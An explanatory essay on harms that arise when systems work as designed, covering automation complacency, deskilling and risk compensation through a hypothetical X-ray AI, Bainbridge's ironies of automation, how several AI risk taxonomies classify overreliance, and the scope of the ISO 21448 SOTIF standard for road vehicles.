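# Hazards that arise when a system works as designed and is used as intended

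## Harm without a failure and without misuse

A system can cause harm even when it works as designed and is used as intended, because people behave differently once it is there. They may watch it less closely, lose the skills it replaces, or take risks they would not otherwise take. Engineers and psychologists have written about such effects in process plants, cockpits and cars since at least the early 1980s, and researchers now ask whether people who supervise AI are affected in the same ways.

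### Terms

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. Risk can therefore rise without any change in a machine or its error rate if the people around it become worse at catching its errors.

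A system fails when it departs from its specification, through a fault or an error in how its makers built it. Misuse is use the maker did not intend, whether malicious, such as faking a recording for political disruption, or careless, such as skipping the instructions to save time. Intended use is the use the maker specifies, including whatever the maker assumes the user will do. These assumptions are easy to overlook. If the instructions tell the user to check every output, for example, the tool's safety depends partly on that checking.

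Behavioural adaptation is a change in people's behaviour that follows the introduction of a system and that its makers did not intend. The usual definition comes from road safety. The OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990) describes behaviours that "may occur following the introduction of changes to the road-vehicle-user system" and that "were not intended by the initiators of the change". This definition covers both good and bad changes. For example, drivers whose cars warn them when they leave their lane also use their turn signals more, according to a literature review by Melman (2015), *State Of The Art Measuring and Modelling Techniques to Asses Behavioral Adaptation*. Melman nevertheless reserves the term for changes that reduce a safety benefit, as road-safety researchers often do. The neutral sense seems better for measurement, since a study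 that looks only for harm will miss any gain.

### Four combinations

Two questions sort most harmful episodes. Did the system meet its specification, and did people use it as intended?

| | People use the system as intended | People misuse the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system departs from its specification** | A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and collides | An attacker exploits a programming flaw to take control of a computer (malicious use) |
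| **The system meets its specification** | Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes follow the vehicle ahead more closely | A driver hangs a bottle on the steering wheel to silence the hands-off alarm (careless use) |

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses the collision as its standard example of an AI accident. The bottle example comes from Melman. Some cars that can steer themselves sound an alarm unless the driver touches the wheel every 10 to 20 seconds, and a driver can prevent the alarm by weighting the wheel with a bottle. The driver does this deliberately but wishes nobody harm, so the use is careless rather than malicious.

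A system can create a hazard without failing or being misused. According to Melman, Sagberg and colleagues found in 1996 that taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes left a shorter gap to the vehicle in front than taxi drivers without them. The brakes worked, and the drivers used them for braking. The shorter gap is a hazard but not yet a harm, and the comparison alone cannot show how many crashes followed, if any.

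Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a much larger example. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, the interlocking schedules of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Historians still dispute how much this mattered, but if it did, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed.

### The X-ray example

A hypothetical hospital buys an AI that drafts reports on X-rays. A radiologist reads each image, corrects the draft if needed and confirms it. The maker has stated how often the AI will miss a finding, and all year the AI stays within that rate. A single miss is an error but not a failure, because the specification allowed for some misses and the maker counted on the radiologist to catch them.

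In the first weeks with the AI, the radiologist reads every image as carefully as before. By the end of the year, the radiologist looks at the images less closely and reads them less well when the AI is unavailable. The hospital has also raised the number of scans per hour. Although the AI performs as well as it did in the first month, more findings are now missing from the reports sent to patients' doctors.

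People monitor a reliable system less closely, which researchers call automation complacency. For example, a radiologist who has confirmed hundreds of correct draft reports may start to skim the images behind them.

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it for a while with a system's help. The radiologist, who used to search each image from scratch, now mostly confirms the findings in a system's draft.

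Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it feel safer. Here the hospital takes the risk, because its managers treat the AI as a second check and give staff less time to do their own checks.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that people become worse at supervising automation as their skills fade is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) focuses mainly on process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stood by for abnormal conditions. Designers tended to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they tried to eliminate the operator's role. But they could automate only the tasks they knew how to automate. The operator was left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, for which the designers had often planned little support.

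Most of the work left to the operator consists of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill and a lighter workload than average. They are probably less practiced and busier than usual at that point.

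People also struggle to monitor a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not do this effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down figures without taking them in.

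If an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. For example, a radiologist who believes that the AI reads images better than most radiologists will not learn much from a disagreement with it.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms provide. Bainbridge also recorded a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by running the process by hand, experience that later generations would not have. Radiologists who trained before the AI arrived are in the same position as those first operators.

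Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously instead of degrading gradually. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

This argument rests on other people's studies rather than an experiment, and part of it depends on time pressure. An operator who must stabilise a plant within minutes cannot first work out what state it is in, while a radiologist can look at an image again. Bainbridge accepted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the points about unused skill and about supervising a superior system do not depend on time pressure, and the hospital's higher quota puts the radiologist under some of it anyway.

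*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. It argues that prolonged use of such agents wears down the attention and judgement that supervision requires. The EU's AI Act makes attentive oversight a condition of proper use. As the paper notes, the Act expects human overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other evidence or to miss what the system does not flag.

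### Whose use counts as intended

That expectation exposes a problem with the table, because "used as intended" may describe either an ideal user who follows the instructions exactly for years or what ordinary users do after six months. The radiologist who skims is carelessly misusing the AI by the first standard but using it normally by the second.

When Tesla gave selected owners a trial version of its Full Self-Driving software, it emailed them instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, pay constant attention and not become complacent. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of that software and of Tesla's older Autopilot. They found that drivers had become complacent with Autopilot over time. Some had knowingly broken the rules by putting weights on the steering wheel. Others had used Autopilot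 on roads it was not intended for, apparently through misunderstanding or inexperience, and others had simply relaxed. The researchers recruited through online Tesla communities, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of behaviour than of how common it is.

Nordhoff and colleagues follow a convention in human factors research that counts overreliance, commonly complacency, as misuse. Under that convention, once a maker tells users to stay attentive, every later lapse of attention counts as misuse. This empties the bottom-left cell of the table by definition, but the number of people hurt stays the same. Even careful writers can easily confuse the terms. Melman treats misuse as a separate category from behavioural adaptation, yet remarks in passing that the taxi drivers "misuse" their shorter braking distance.

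Standards bodies define misuse differently. ISO/IEC define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The radiologist's skimming would probably qualify. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC (2021), in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, set a stricter test, under which use is misuse only if it departs from the manufacturer's information and also lies outside the normally expected use. If most radiologists skim after six months, skimming is normally expected and is hard to call misuse on this wording. SOTIF, the automotive standard for the safety of systems that work as designed, has yet another definition.

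Whether a behaviour is labelled misuse affects the choice of remedy more than the duty to look for hazards. ISO/IEC require drafters of standards to consider predictable behaviour whether or not the supplier intended it. But someone who sees the behaviour as misuse is likely to add a warning, and ISO/IEC rank information for users last among ways of reducing risk, behind safer design and protective devices, partly because users may not follow it.

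What counts as a failure can also vary. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, judge failure by a system's purpose as well as its written specification. A service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was at fault. They concede that this makes failures "subjective and disputable". A critic could say that the X-ray AI failed in this sense, because its makers never specified how it should affect a radiologist's attention. The judgment also depends on whether the system includes the radiologist. The AI alone performs as specified all year, but the AI and the radiologist together let through more errors in December than they did in January.

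A workable way to separate misuse from intended use is to ask whether the user decided to change their behaviour or drifted into the change. The driver with the bottle decided to defeat a safeguard, which Melman sets apart as cheating the system. The radiologist whose attention declines over months made no such decision, and an assessment that assumes one may describe users who don't exist. This test doesn't settle some cases, such as the drivers who misunderstood where Autopilot would work. The assessor also needs to specify which users and when, because adaptation differs between groups and changes over time within one person, as *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* notes of drivers.

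The hospital's quota is harder to classify, because managers chose to raise it but may have broken no instruction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, bases an AI system's intended purpose on the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as its instructions for use. Suppose the maker promises faster reporting in its brochure but tells radiologists in the manual to read every image carefully. A hospital that raises the quota is using the system as advertised, but radiologists who try to keep up may no longer have time to follow the manual.

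## Where AI risk taxonomies place these harms

Organisations often start a risk assessment from a published list of AI risks. If a hazard is missing from the list, or appears under a heading that suggests the wrong remedy, the assessors may never test for it.

The X-ray example has four parts to classify: the AI's missed finding, the radiologist's reduced checking, the radiologist's deskilling and the managers' higher quota. Most taxonomies have an obvious place for the missed finding. They differ on how to classify the reduced checking and the deskilling, and none of the main ones has a heading for risk compensation such as the managers' higher quota.

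### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers have commonly divided AI risk into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse. The X-ray example fits neither category well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in 2019 that this division draws attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They argued that technologies that "behave just as intended" can still do harm by changing people's incentives and circumstances. They called the approach that considers these effects the structural perspective.

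They also gave a rough way to tell when a structural explanation applies. Explaining a harm as an accident or misuse assumes that it would be much less likely if one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, behaved differently. If the cause is structural, changing one agent's behavior leaves the risk roughly the same. With an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

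Their main AI example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

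The hospital's quota resembles the Uber case. If hospitals compete on reporting speed, a manager who lowers the quota may soon have to raise it again. Among other questions, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend asking whether a technology creates new trade-offs between safety and performance. The hospital's AI does this by making less careful reading look acceptable.

The radiologist's skimming is harder to classify. If this radiologist went back to reading every image carefully, fewer errors would reach patients, so the cause doesn't look structural. But if the hospital replaced the radiologist, the new one would probably start skimming too. The classification depends on whether the assessor imagines changing the radiologist's behaviour or hiring someone else. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer questions to guide thinking but don't specify which change to imagine, so two careful assessors could reach different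 answers.

Dafoe is also a co-author of a more formal version from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so.
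- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

The missed finding is a mistake, and the quota is a structural risk if competition drives it. Reduced checking and deskilling don't fit clearly into either category. The definition of a mistake covers only what the AI does, and these harms don't seem to be structural risks either, because a more attentive radiologist could have prevented them. The paper describes its areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", so these cases don't contradict it.

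The paper nevertheless excludes both mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and describes such harm as unlikely to result from mistakes if developers follow ordinary safety engineering. It describes structural risks as hard for a developer to address, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions.

They suggest four remedies for mistakes, two of which matter for the X-ray example. One is to make the AI more capable. If Bainbridge was right that people find it hardest to supervise systems that rarely go wrong, the radiologist will check a more accurate AI less, and the hospital will lose part of the gain. The other is to deploy in stages, which would help only if the stages last long enough for the radiologist's habits to change.

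### Systemic risk or misuse

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts skill loss and automation bias under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes a tool built solely to read X-rays. But the section relies partly on medical evidence, including a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it.

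The report defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This definition doesn't fit the radiologist's case, because her attention could decline in the same way even if no other hospital used the AI. It would fit a later stage, in which so many radiologists had lost their skill that hospitals could no longer find anyone to take over or to train beginners. But Bengio and colleagues describe such society-wide effects as highly speculative, and their evidence is about individuals.

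According to the report, people who hand mental work to a system may engage less with the reasoning behind it, taking mental shortcuts, overlooking signs of error, or assuming that the system's judgement is better than their own. The report mentions that organisations could test for overreliance by periodically examining their staff or running "reliance drills", but it sets out no procedure or pass mark. It adds that researchers have few long-term studies and little access to data on real use, so they cannot easily tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change.

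The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies the same behaviour differently. The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks, including "Human-AI Configuration", which covers people over-relying on an AI, deferring to it too readily, treating it as human or becoming emotionally entangled with it. NIST expects overreliance to grow as the technology becomes more reliable, which fits the radiologist's year well. The entry also covers the opposite error, in which experts are unnecessarily averse to a useful system and avoid it. An assessor needs to consider both errors, because a remedy that makes radiologists afraid to trust the AI could deprive patients of its correct findings.

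In a footnote, NIST suggests one way an organisation could group the twelve risks, with Human-AI Configuration under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", but notes that some risks cut across the groups. NIST based this grouping partly on an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition treats automation bias as systemic. The choice of group again affects the remedy, since an assessor who files the radiologist's skimming under systemic risk may leave it to governments instead of adding a warning.

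In another footnote, about unequal performance between groups, NIST points out that harm presupposes a baseline, and it prefers examples in which people are worse off than they would have been without any AI. The choice of baseline also matters in the X-ray example. More findings are missed in December than in January, but there may still be fewer misses than before the hospital bought the AI. In that case the hospital has lost part of a benefit, and whether this is a harm depends on which period December is compared with. An assessor who never measured the radiologists' performance before the AI arrived can't tell whether December is better or worse than that earlier period.

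### The AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest attempt to reconcile these lists. It takes 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorts them in two ways.

Slattery and colleagues' causal taxonomy classifies risks by which entity caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. The radiologist's reduced checking is unintentional and arises after deployment. Its entity is "Other" rather than human or AI, because "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI. About 21% of the coded risks are in this category, but it also includes risks whose source the original framework left ambiguous or unspecified, so the figure doesn't measure the share that arises from interaction. Slattery and colleagues note that existing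 taxonomies rarely theorised interactions between people and AI.

The repository's domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Reduced checking belongs in subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes harm from inappropriate reliance on AI in critical situations such as medical emergencies. Deskilling fits better in 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", whose description mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The missed finding could go in 7.3, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably. One chain of events therefore falls under three subdomains, and the repository does not record how risks interact, how likely they are, or how severe they are.

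The repository can only be as detailed as the frameworks it draws on, which cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average. Its compilers also excluded documents about a single category of risk or a single sector. This was sensible for a review of general frameworks, but it leaves out most of the human factors literature, where researchers have worked out how these effects arise and how to measure them.

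| Taxonomy | Reduced checking | Deskilling | Higher quota | Help with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Unclear | Unclear | Structural | Questions to ask |
| Shah and colleagues | Between mistakes and structural risks | Between mistakes and structural risks | Structural risks, if competition drives it | None for these effects |
| Bengio and colleagues | Systemic risks (human autonomy) | Systemic risks (human autonomy) | No clear place | A mention of staff tests and reliance drills |
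| NIST | Human-AI Configuration | Not named in the definition | No clear place | A general list of suggested actions |
| Slattery and colleagues | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | 5.2, loss of agency and autonomy | No clear place | None |

Including a risk in a taxonomy does not guarantee that it will get much attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on the repository's 24 subdomains. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, but twentieth when they rated severity. The researchers suggest that the severity scale, which ran up to more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, may have missed part of what worried people. The two rankings also came from different groups, because experts could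 choose any risk as a top concern but rated severity only for risks within their expertise. An organisation that sets priorities by severity alone would probably address overreliance late, even though the experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to it.

### Scenarios from a language model

Taxonomies built from incident reports also miss harms that went unnoticed or unrecorded, and a slow decline in skill may never produce an event to report. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to avoid this problem by generating risks in advance. They took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked a language model, gpt-4o-mini, what could go wrong if an AI agent were involved in each. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each one by severity and by whether the agent replaced or supported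 the worker in the task.

The second-largest category, with 1,782 scenarios (21.3% of the total), was "capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent. Most of these scenarios described workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The AI supported a worker in 97% of the category's scenarios, and the model rated 79% as "limited" in severity, the second-lowest of four levels.

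A language model generated the scenarios, so these shares show how readily one model produces such stories when told to consider how people interact with agents. They are not real-world frequencies, as La Malfa and colleagues warn. Forty-five workers gave a sample of 450 scenarios from their own occupations an average plausibility score of about 4 out of 5, but a plausible scenario may still be rare.

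Part of the 97% result follows from the definitions, because if an agent takes over a task completely, the scenario no longer contains a worker whose checking could decline. Bainbridge's plant operators, who lost skill while supervising automated control, also don't fit neatly into this division. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that many real deployments are hybrids.

Their most useful result for classification comes from a smaller study, in which 26 workers sorted risk scenarios using three taxonomies. When the workers used the repository's seven domains, 52% of their choices were "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The scenarios covered many kinds of risk, so this does not show where people would put overreliance, but it does suggest that they tend to put whatever looks like an AI error under a broad technical heading. A hospital that files the X-ray example there will examine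 the AI, find that it performs within its stated rate, and may close the case.

### Whether "structural" already covers them

The categories "structural" and "systemic" only partly cover these harms, so a further category may still be needed. The debate about the word "structural" shows why the coverage is incomplete.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that describing human extinction caused by AI as an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better. Describing it as misuse, Krueger argued, suggests that somebody wanted it to happen, which hardly anyone does. Krueger expected most of the danger to come from people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, and therefore regarded most of it as structural, like climate change.

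Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the words have nearly the opposite effect when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and also blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought structural explanations often describe reality better. Without them, people may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

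Each seems right about a different part of the X-ray example. As Krueger's argument implies, telling managers to be more careful will not hold the quota down for long if the hospital's income depends on speed. But calling reduced checking a "structural" problem may lead the maker to treat it as society's responsibility, even though the maker could have measured the effect in a trial.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a perspective from which to examine any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, and an assessor can't set a hazard aside by classifying it as structural. In a later comment, the post's author called sorting risks into these categories unnecessary and confusing, and said the important thing is to remember that things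 go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination.

The radiologist's case fits none of the three categories. There is no malice, and the radiologist was competent when the AI came into use. The quota adds an incentive to skim, but attention would probably decline even without it. A structural category defined by incentives covers the hospital's decision but leaves out much of what happens to the radiologist.

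### Whether they are design failures

Perhaps all these harms are design failures in the broad sense of failure used by Avižienis and colleagues, which includes faults in the specification itself.

There are good reasons to accept this view as an account of responsibility. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Bainbridge published her argument in 1983, so a company that sells an X-ray AI today can hardly call reduced checking an unforeseeable accident. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also assigned high responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to the developers of general-purpose AI, and at most moderate responsibility to users.

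It works less well as a way of finding hazards. Engineers test for failure by comparing a system with its specification, and the X-ray AI passes. If every harm counts as a design failure regardless of the specification, the term no longer separates faults this test can detect from effects it can't. The maker also doesn't control everything that matters, since the hospital raised the quota after buying the AI.

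The design view becomes more useful if the maker acts on it in advance. For example, the specification could require radiologists to catch a stated share of the AI's misses after six months of ordinary use. Engineers could then test for a change in the radiologists' behaviour in a trial, and the AI would fail if they caught too few. But someone would first have to recognise the hazard and choose the required share.

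### Whether they need a category of their own

The best argument for a separate category is that existing taxonomies classify these harms inconsistently. NIST's footnote and the *International AI Safety Report* differ on whether overreliance is misuse or systemic, and the DeepMind paper has no clear place for it. Shah and colleagues chose that paper's four areas to group risks that call for similar remedies. By that standard, the case for a new area is fairly strong, because blocking malicious users doesn't help the radiologist, and correcting the AI's errors may reduce checking further.

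However, harms within the group also need different remedies. Practice without the AI might preserve the radiologist's skill but would not lower the quota. Giving these harms a category of their own would also separate the radiologist's behaviour from the AI's error rate, although the number of findings that patients' doctors never hear about depends on both. The repository already has a domain for human-computer interaction, and it has not produced a test.

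Adding a question to every entry in a risk register therefore seems more useful than adding another category. Whichever category an assessor chooses, the entry should state whose behaviour could change once the system works well, over what period, and what measurement would reveal the change. The X-ray AI would need at least three such entries. One would track the share of the AI's misses that radiologists catch each month. Another would compare how well radiologists read images without the AI before its introduction and a year later. A third would track scans per hour, which the hospital probably already records but may never have treated as safety data.

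## What the SOTIF standard covers and where it stops

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), is a standard for hazards that arise without a fault (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It applies only to road vehicles, so a hospital could not use it to approve an X-ray AI. But it covers drivers who stop paying attention or trust the car too much, so it is a natural place to look for a method.

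### Why ISO 26262 needed a companion

The older series, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how well a driver could control the result. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this approach implicitly assumes a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design.

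That assumption fails for cars that have to interpret their surroundings. For example, a camera that is working perfectly may not recognise a lorry lying on its side. ISO 21448 therefore deals with functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits on performance. If a cruise control's specification doesn't fully set out what distance to keep, the car may follow too closely while still meeting the specification. A sensor whose range is too short has a performance limit.

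ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. Checking a car against its specification will not reveal a gap in the specification, so engineers also have to test the car in a wide range of conditions.

### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO describes a chain of causes that leads to harm. One of its examples is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle:

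1. The triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, such as its position on a bend.
2. This condition exposes a functional insufficiency, here the system's limited accuracy in classifying objects.
3. The car then behaves hazardously by braking hard on an open motorway.
4. The braking creates a hazard, such as a collision from behind.
5. Harm follows if another car is close behind and its driver can't stop in time.

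The standard's diagrams use the term "hazardous event" for a hazard combined with conditions in which it can cause harm, though according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), ISO never explicitly defines the term. ISO always treats the vehicle's behavior as the source of the harm and a person's failure to control the event as a contributing factor.

The X-ray AI fits the same chain. A fracture at an unusual angle is the triggering condition, the AI's limited accuracy is the insufficiency, and a draft report that omits the fracture is the hazardous behaviour.

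ISO also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether engineers know about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. For example, engineers may know that low sun blinds a camera but not that a certain mural confuses it. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), ISO expects engineers to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and change the design until their risk is acceptable. For the unknown hazardous ones, ISO expects statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

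The size of each area represents a number of scenarios, not an amount of risk. A scenario counts as hazardous because of what the car does in it, so it stays in the same area when the driver becomes less attentive. A stretch of road where the car sometimes drifts out of its lane stays in the "known hazardous" area all year, even as the driver's attention declines and the drift becomes more likely to end in a crash.

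### The inattentive driver and the camera

ISO defines misuse as use "in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". The term covers careless use and misunderstandings, but not deliberate alterations to the system or use meant to cause harm.

Direct misuse can make the car behave hazardously. For example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the car's hazardous behaviour harder to control or the resulting injuries worse, but can't cause the behaviour itself. Examples are a driver who falls asleep while supervising the car and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car is moving.

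ISO works through one case of indirect misuse in detail. A car has a Level 2 motorway assistant, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary. A camera inside the car checks that the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, several things have to coincide:

- A triggering condition exposes a weakness in the car's sensing, and the car takes a wrong trajectory.
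- The driver is inattentive and doesn't notice in time.
- Another triggering condition exposes a weakness in the camera, which fails to detect the inattention.

ISO counts the camera's weakness as a functional insufficiency in its own right, so the maker can't dismiss the crash as the driver's fault and has to consider how the car could have prevented or detected the inattention.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the car takes a wrong trajectory once in 10,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and the camera misses 10% of that inattention. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 2 million hours. If after a year the driver is inattentive 20% of the time, they coincide once in 500,000 hours, even though the steering and camera are as good as before. An update that halved the number of wrong trajectories would only improve this to once in a million hours.

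The three may not be independent, since darkness could affect both the road sensors and the camera. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO requires analysts to account for a similar dependence between triggering conditions and the scenarios in which they occur.

### Inattention as misuse

The standard therefore covers inattention and overconfidence. Its introduction gives lack of attention in a Level 2 car as an example, and a note to the definition of misuse mentions overconfidence in the system as a cause. But ISO mainly classifies the resulting behaviour as misuse. By this definition, a driver who gradually relaxes in a car that has steered well for months is misusing it, even if most drivers do the same.

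In a table of hazard sources, ISO lists user inattentiveness, along with confusion and overload, as a possible result of poor interface design. Inattention caused by a bad display therefore counts as a problem with the system, but the table has no obvious place for inattention caused by the car's good record.

This classification leads engineers to ask whether the car can prevent or detect a given lapse, and they may not ask how much more often drivers will lapse in a year's time. For example, *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) uses a misuse scenario in a driving simulator to check that the interface tells drivers clearly what the system is doing. Such a test can expose a misunderstanding, but a simulator session is too short to show habits that form over months. Some SOTIF research leaves the driver out altogether. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for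 analysing errors in AI-based driving systems, excludes foreseeable misuse.

ISO also excludes "feature abuse", deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment gave the example of a substitute hand that fools the steering-wheel sensor. A driver who hangs a bottle on the wheel is therefore outside the standard. If the driver started doing this because the car had steered well for a year, the standard covers the overconfidence but not the abuse that resulted from it.

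### What the standard leaves out

Three effects lie near the limits of what the standard covers. Users' attention declines over months, they lose skills they need when the system is off, and their exposure to hazards increases while the system performs correctly.

Under the standard's definitions, a triggering condition may consist of several conditions that develop gradually. However, ISO doesn't treat indirect misuse as a triggering condition, because an inattentive driver can't cause the car to behave hazardously. An analyst can include an inattentive driver in a scenario, but the definitions don't account for drivers becoming less attentive the longer the car performs well. An estimate of inattention based on people new to the car will be too low for drivers who become complacent over time, as many of the Autopilot users interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues did.

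Lost skill is a clearer gap. Suppose someone uses a lane-keeping system every day for a year, then borrows an older car and drives it badly. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. The older car responds correctly to its driver's inputs, so under this definition there is no hazard to analyse. The standard can cover lost skill when the system hands back control. At Level 3, where the car drives itself but may prompt a person to take over, ISO specifies a user who is "able to operate the vehicle". An analyst could ask whether the user still fits that description after a year, but the standard would still not cover the drive in the borrowed car.

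Whether the standard accounts for extra exposure depends on what causes the crash. A driver who relies on the system and starts to drive in fog will meet more of the conditions that confuse its sensors. ISO's method can handle this if somebody updates the estimate of how often people drive in fog. It doesn't handle extra driving in which the system makes no additional errors. One of ISO's examples of an acceptance criterion, the standard's term for a limit on tolerable risk, is one accident per given number of kilometres. If a comfortable system leads people to drive 20% further at the same accident rate, the car still meets the criterion even though there are 20% more accidents.

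Koopman and Widen give a similar example. Even if robotaxis were as safe as cars with human drivers, they would be far more dangerous than mass transit, so deaths could rise if they attracted passengers from buses and trains. Losing those passengers could also reduce funding for the safer services. The additional travel may be worth the risk to the people who choose it, but a criterion that counts accidents per kilometre doesn't measure the change.

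### Whether the standard could absorb them

A defender of the standard could reply that it already has two ways to deal with these effects.

One of the standard's concepts is an insufficient specification. ISO allows a description of how people will use the car to include assumptions about human operation, and it counts requirements that come out of a hazard analysis as part of the specification. If a maker assumed that drivers would stay as attentive as they were in their first week, the specification was incomplete. That gap also contributed to the car's inability to prevent or detect indirect misuse, which matches ISO's definition of an insufficiency.

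The other is clause 13, which ISO added in 2022 to cover the period after release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, it requires makers to plan how they will monitor cars in use, and makers may have to reconsider the risk if they discover new hazards or their assumptions change. Such assumptions include environmental conditions and traffic regulations, and a maker could add assumptions about the driver's attention.

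US regulators have treated driver inattention partly as a problem with the car. Koopman and Widen describe an investigation into a driving system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The common theme behind the eventual recall was that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive and to prevent its use in unsuitable conditions, and the recall didn't depend on one reproducible defect.

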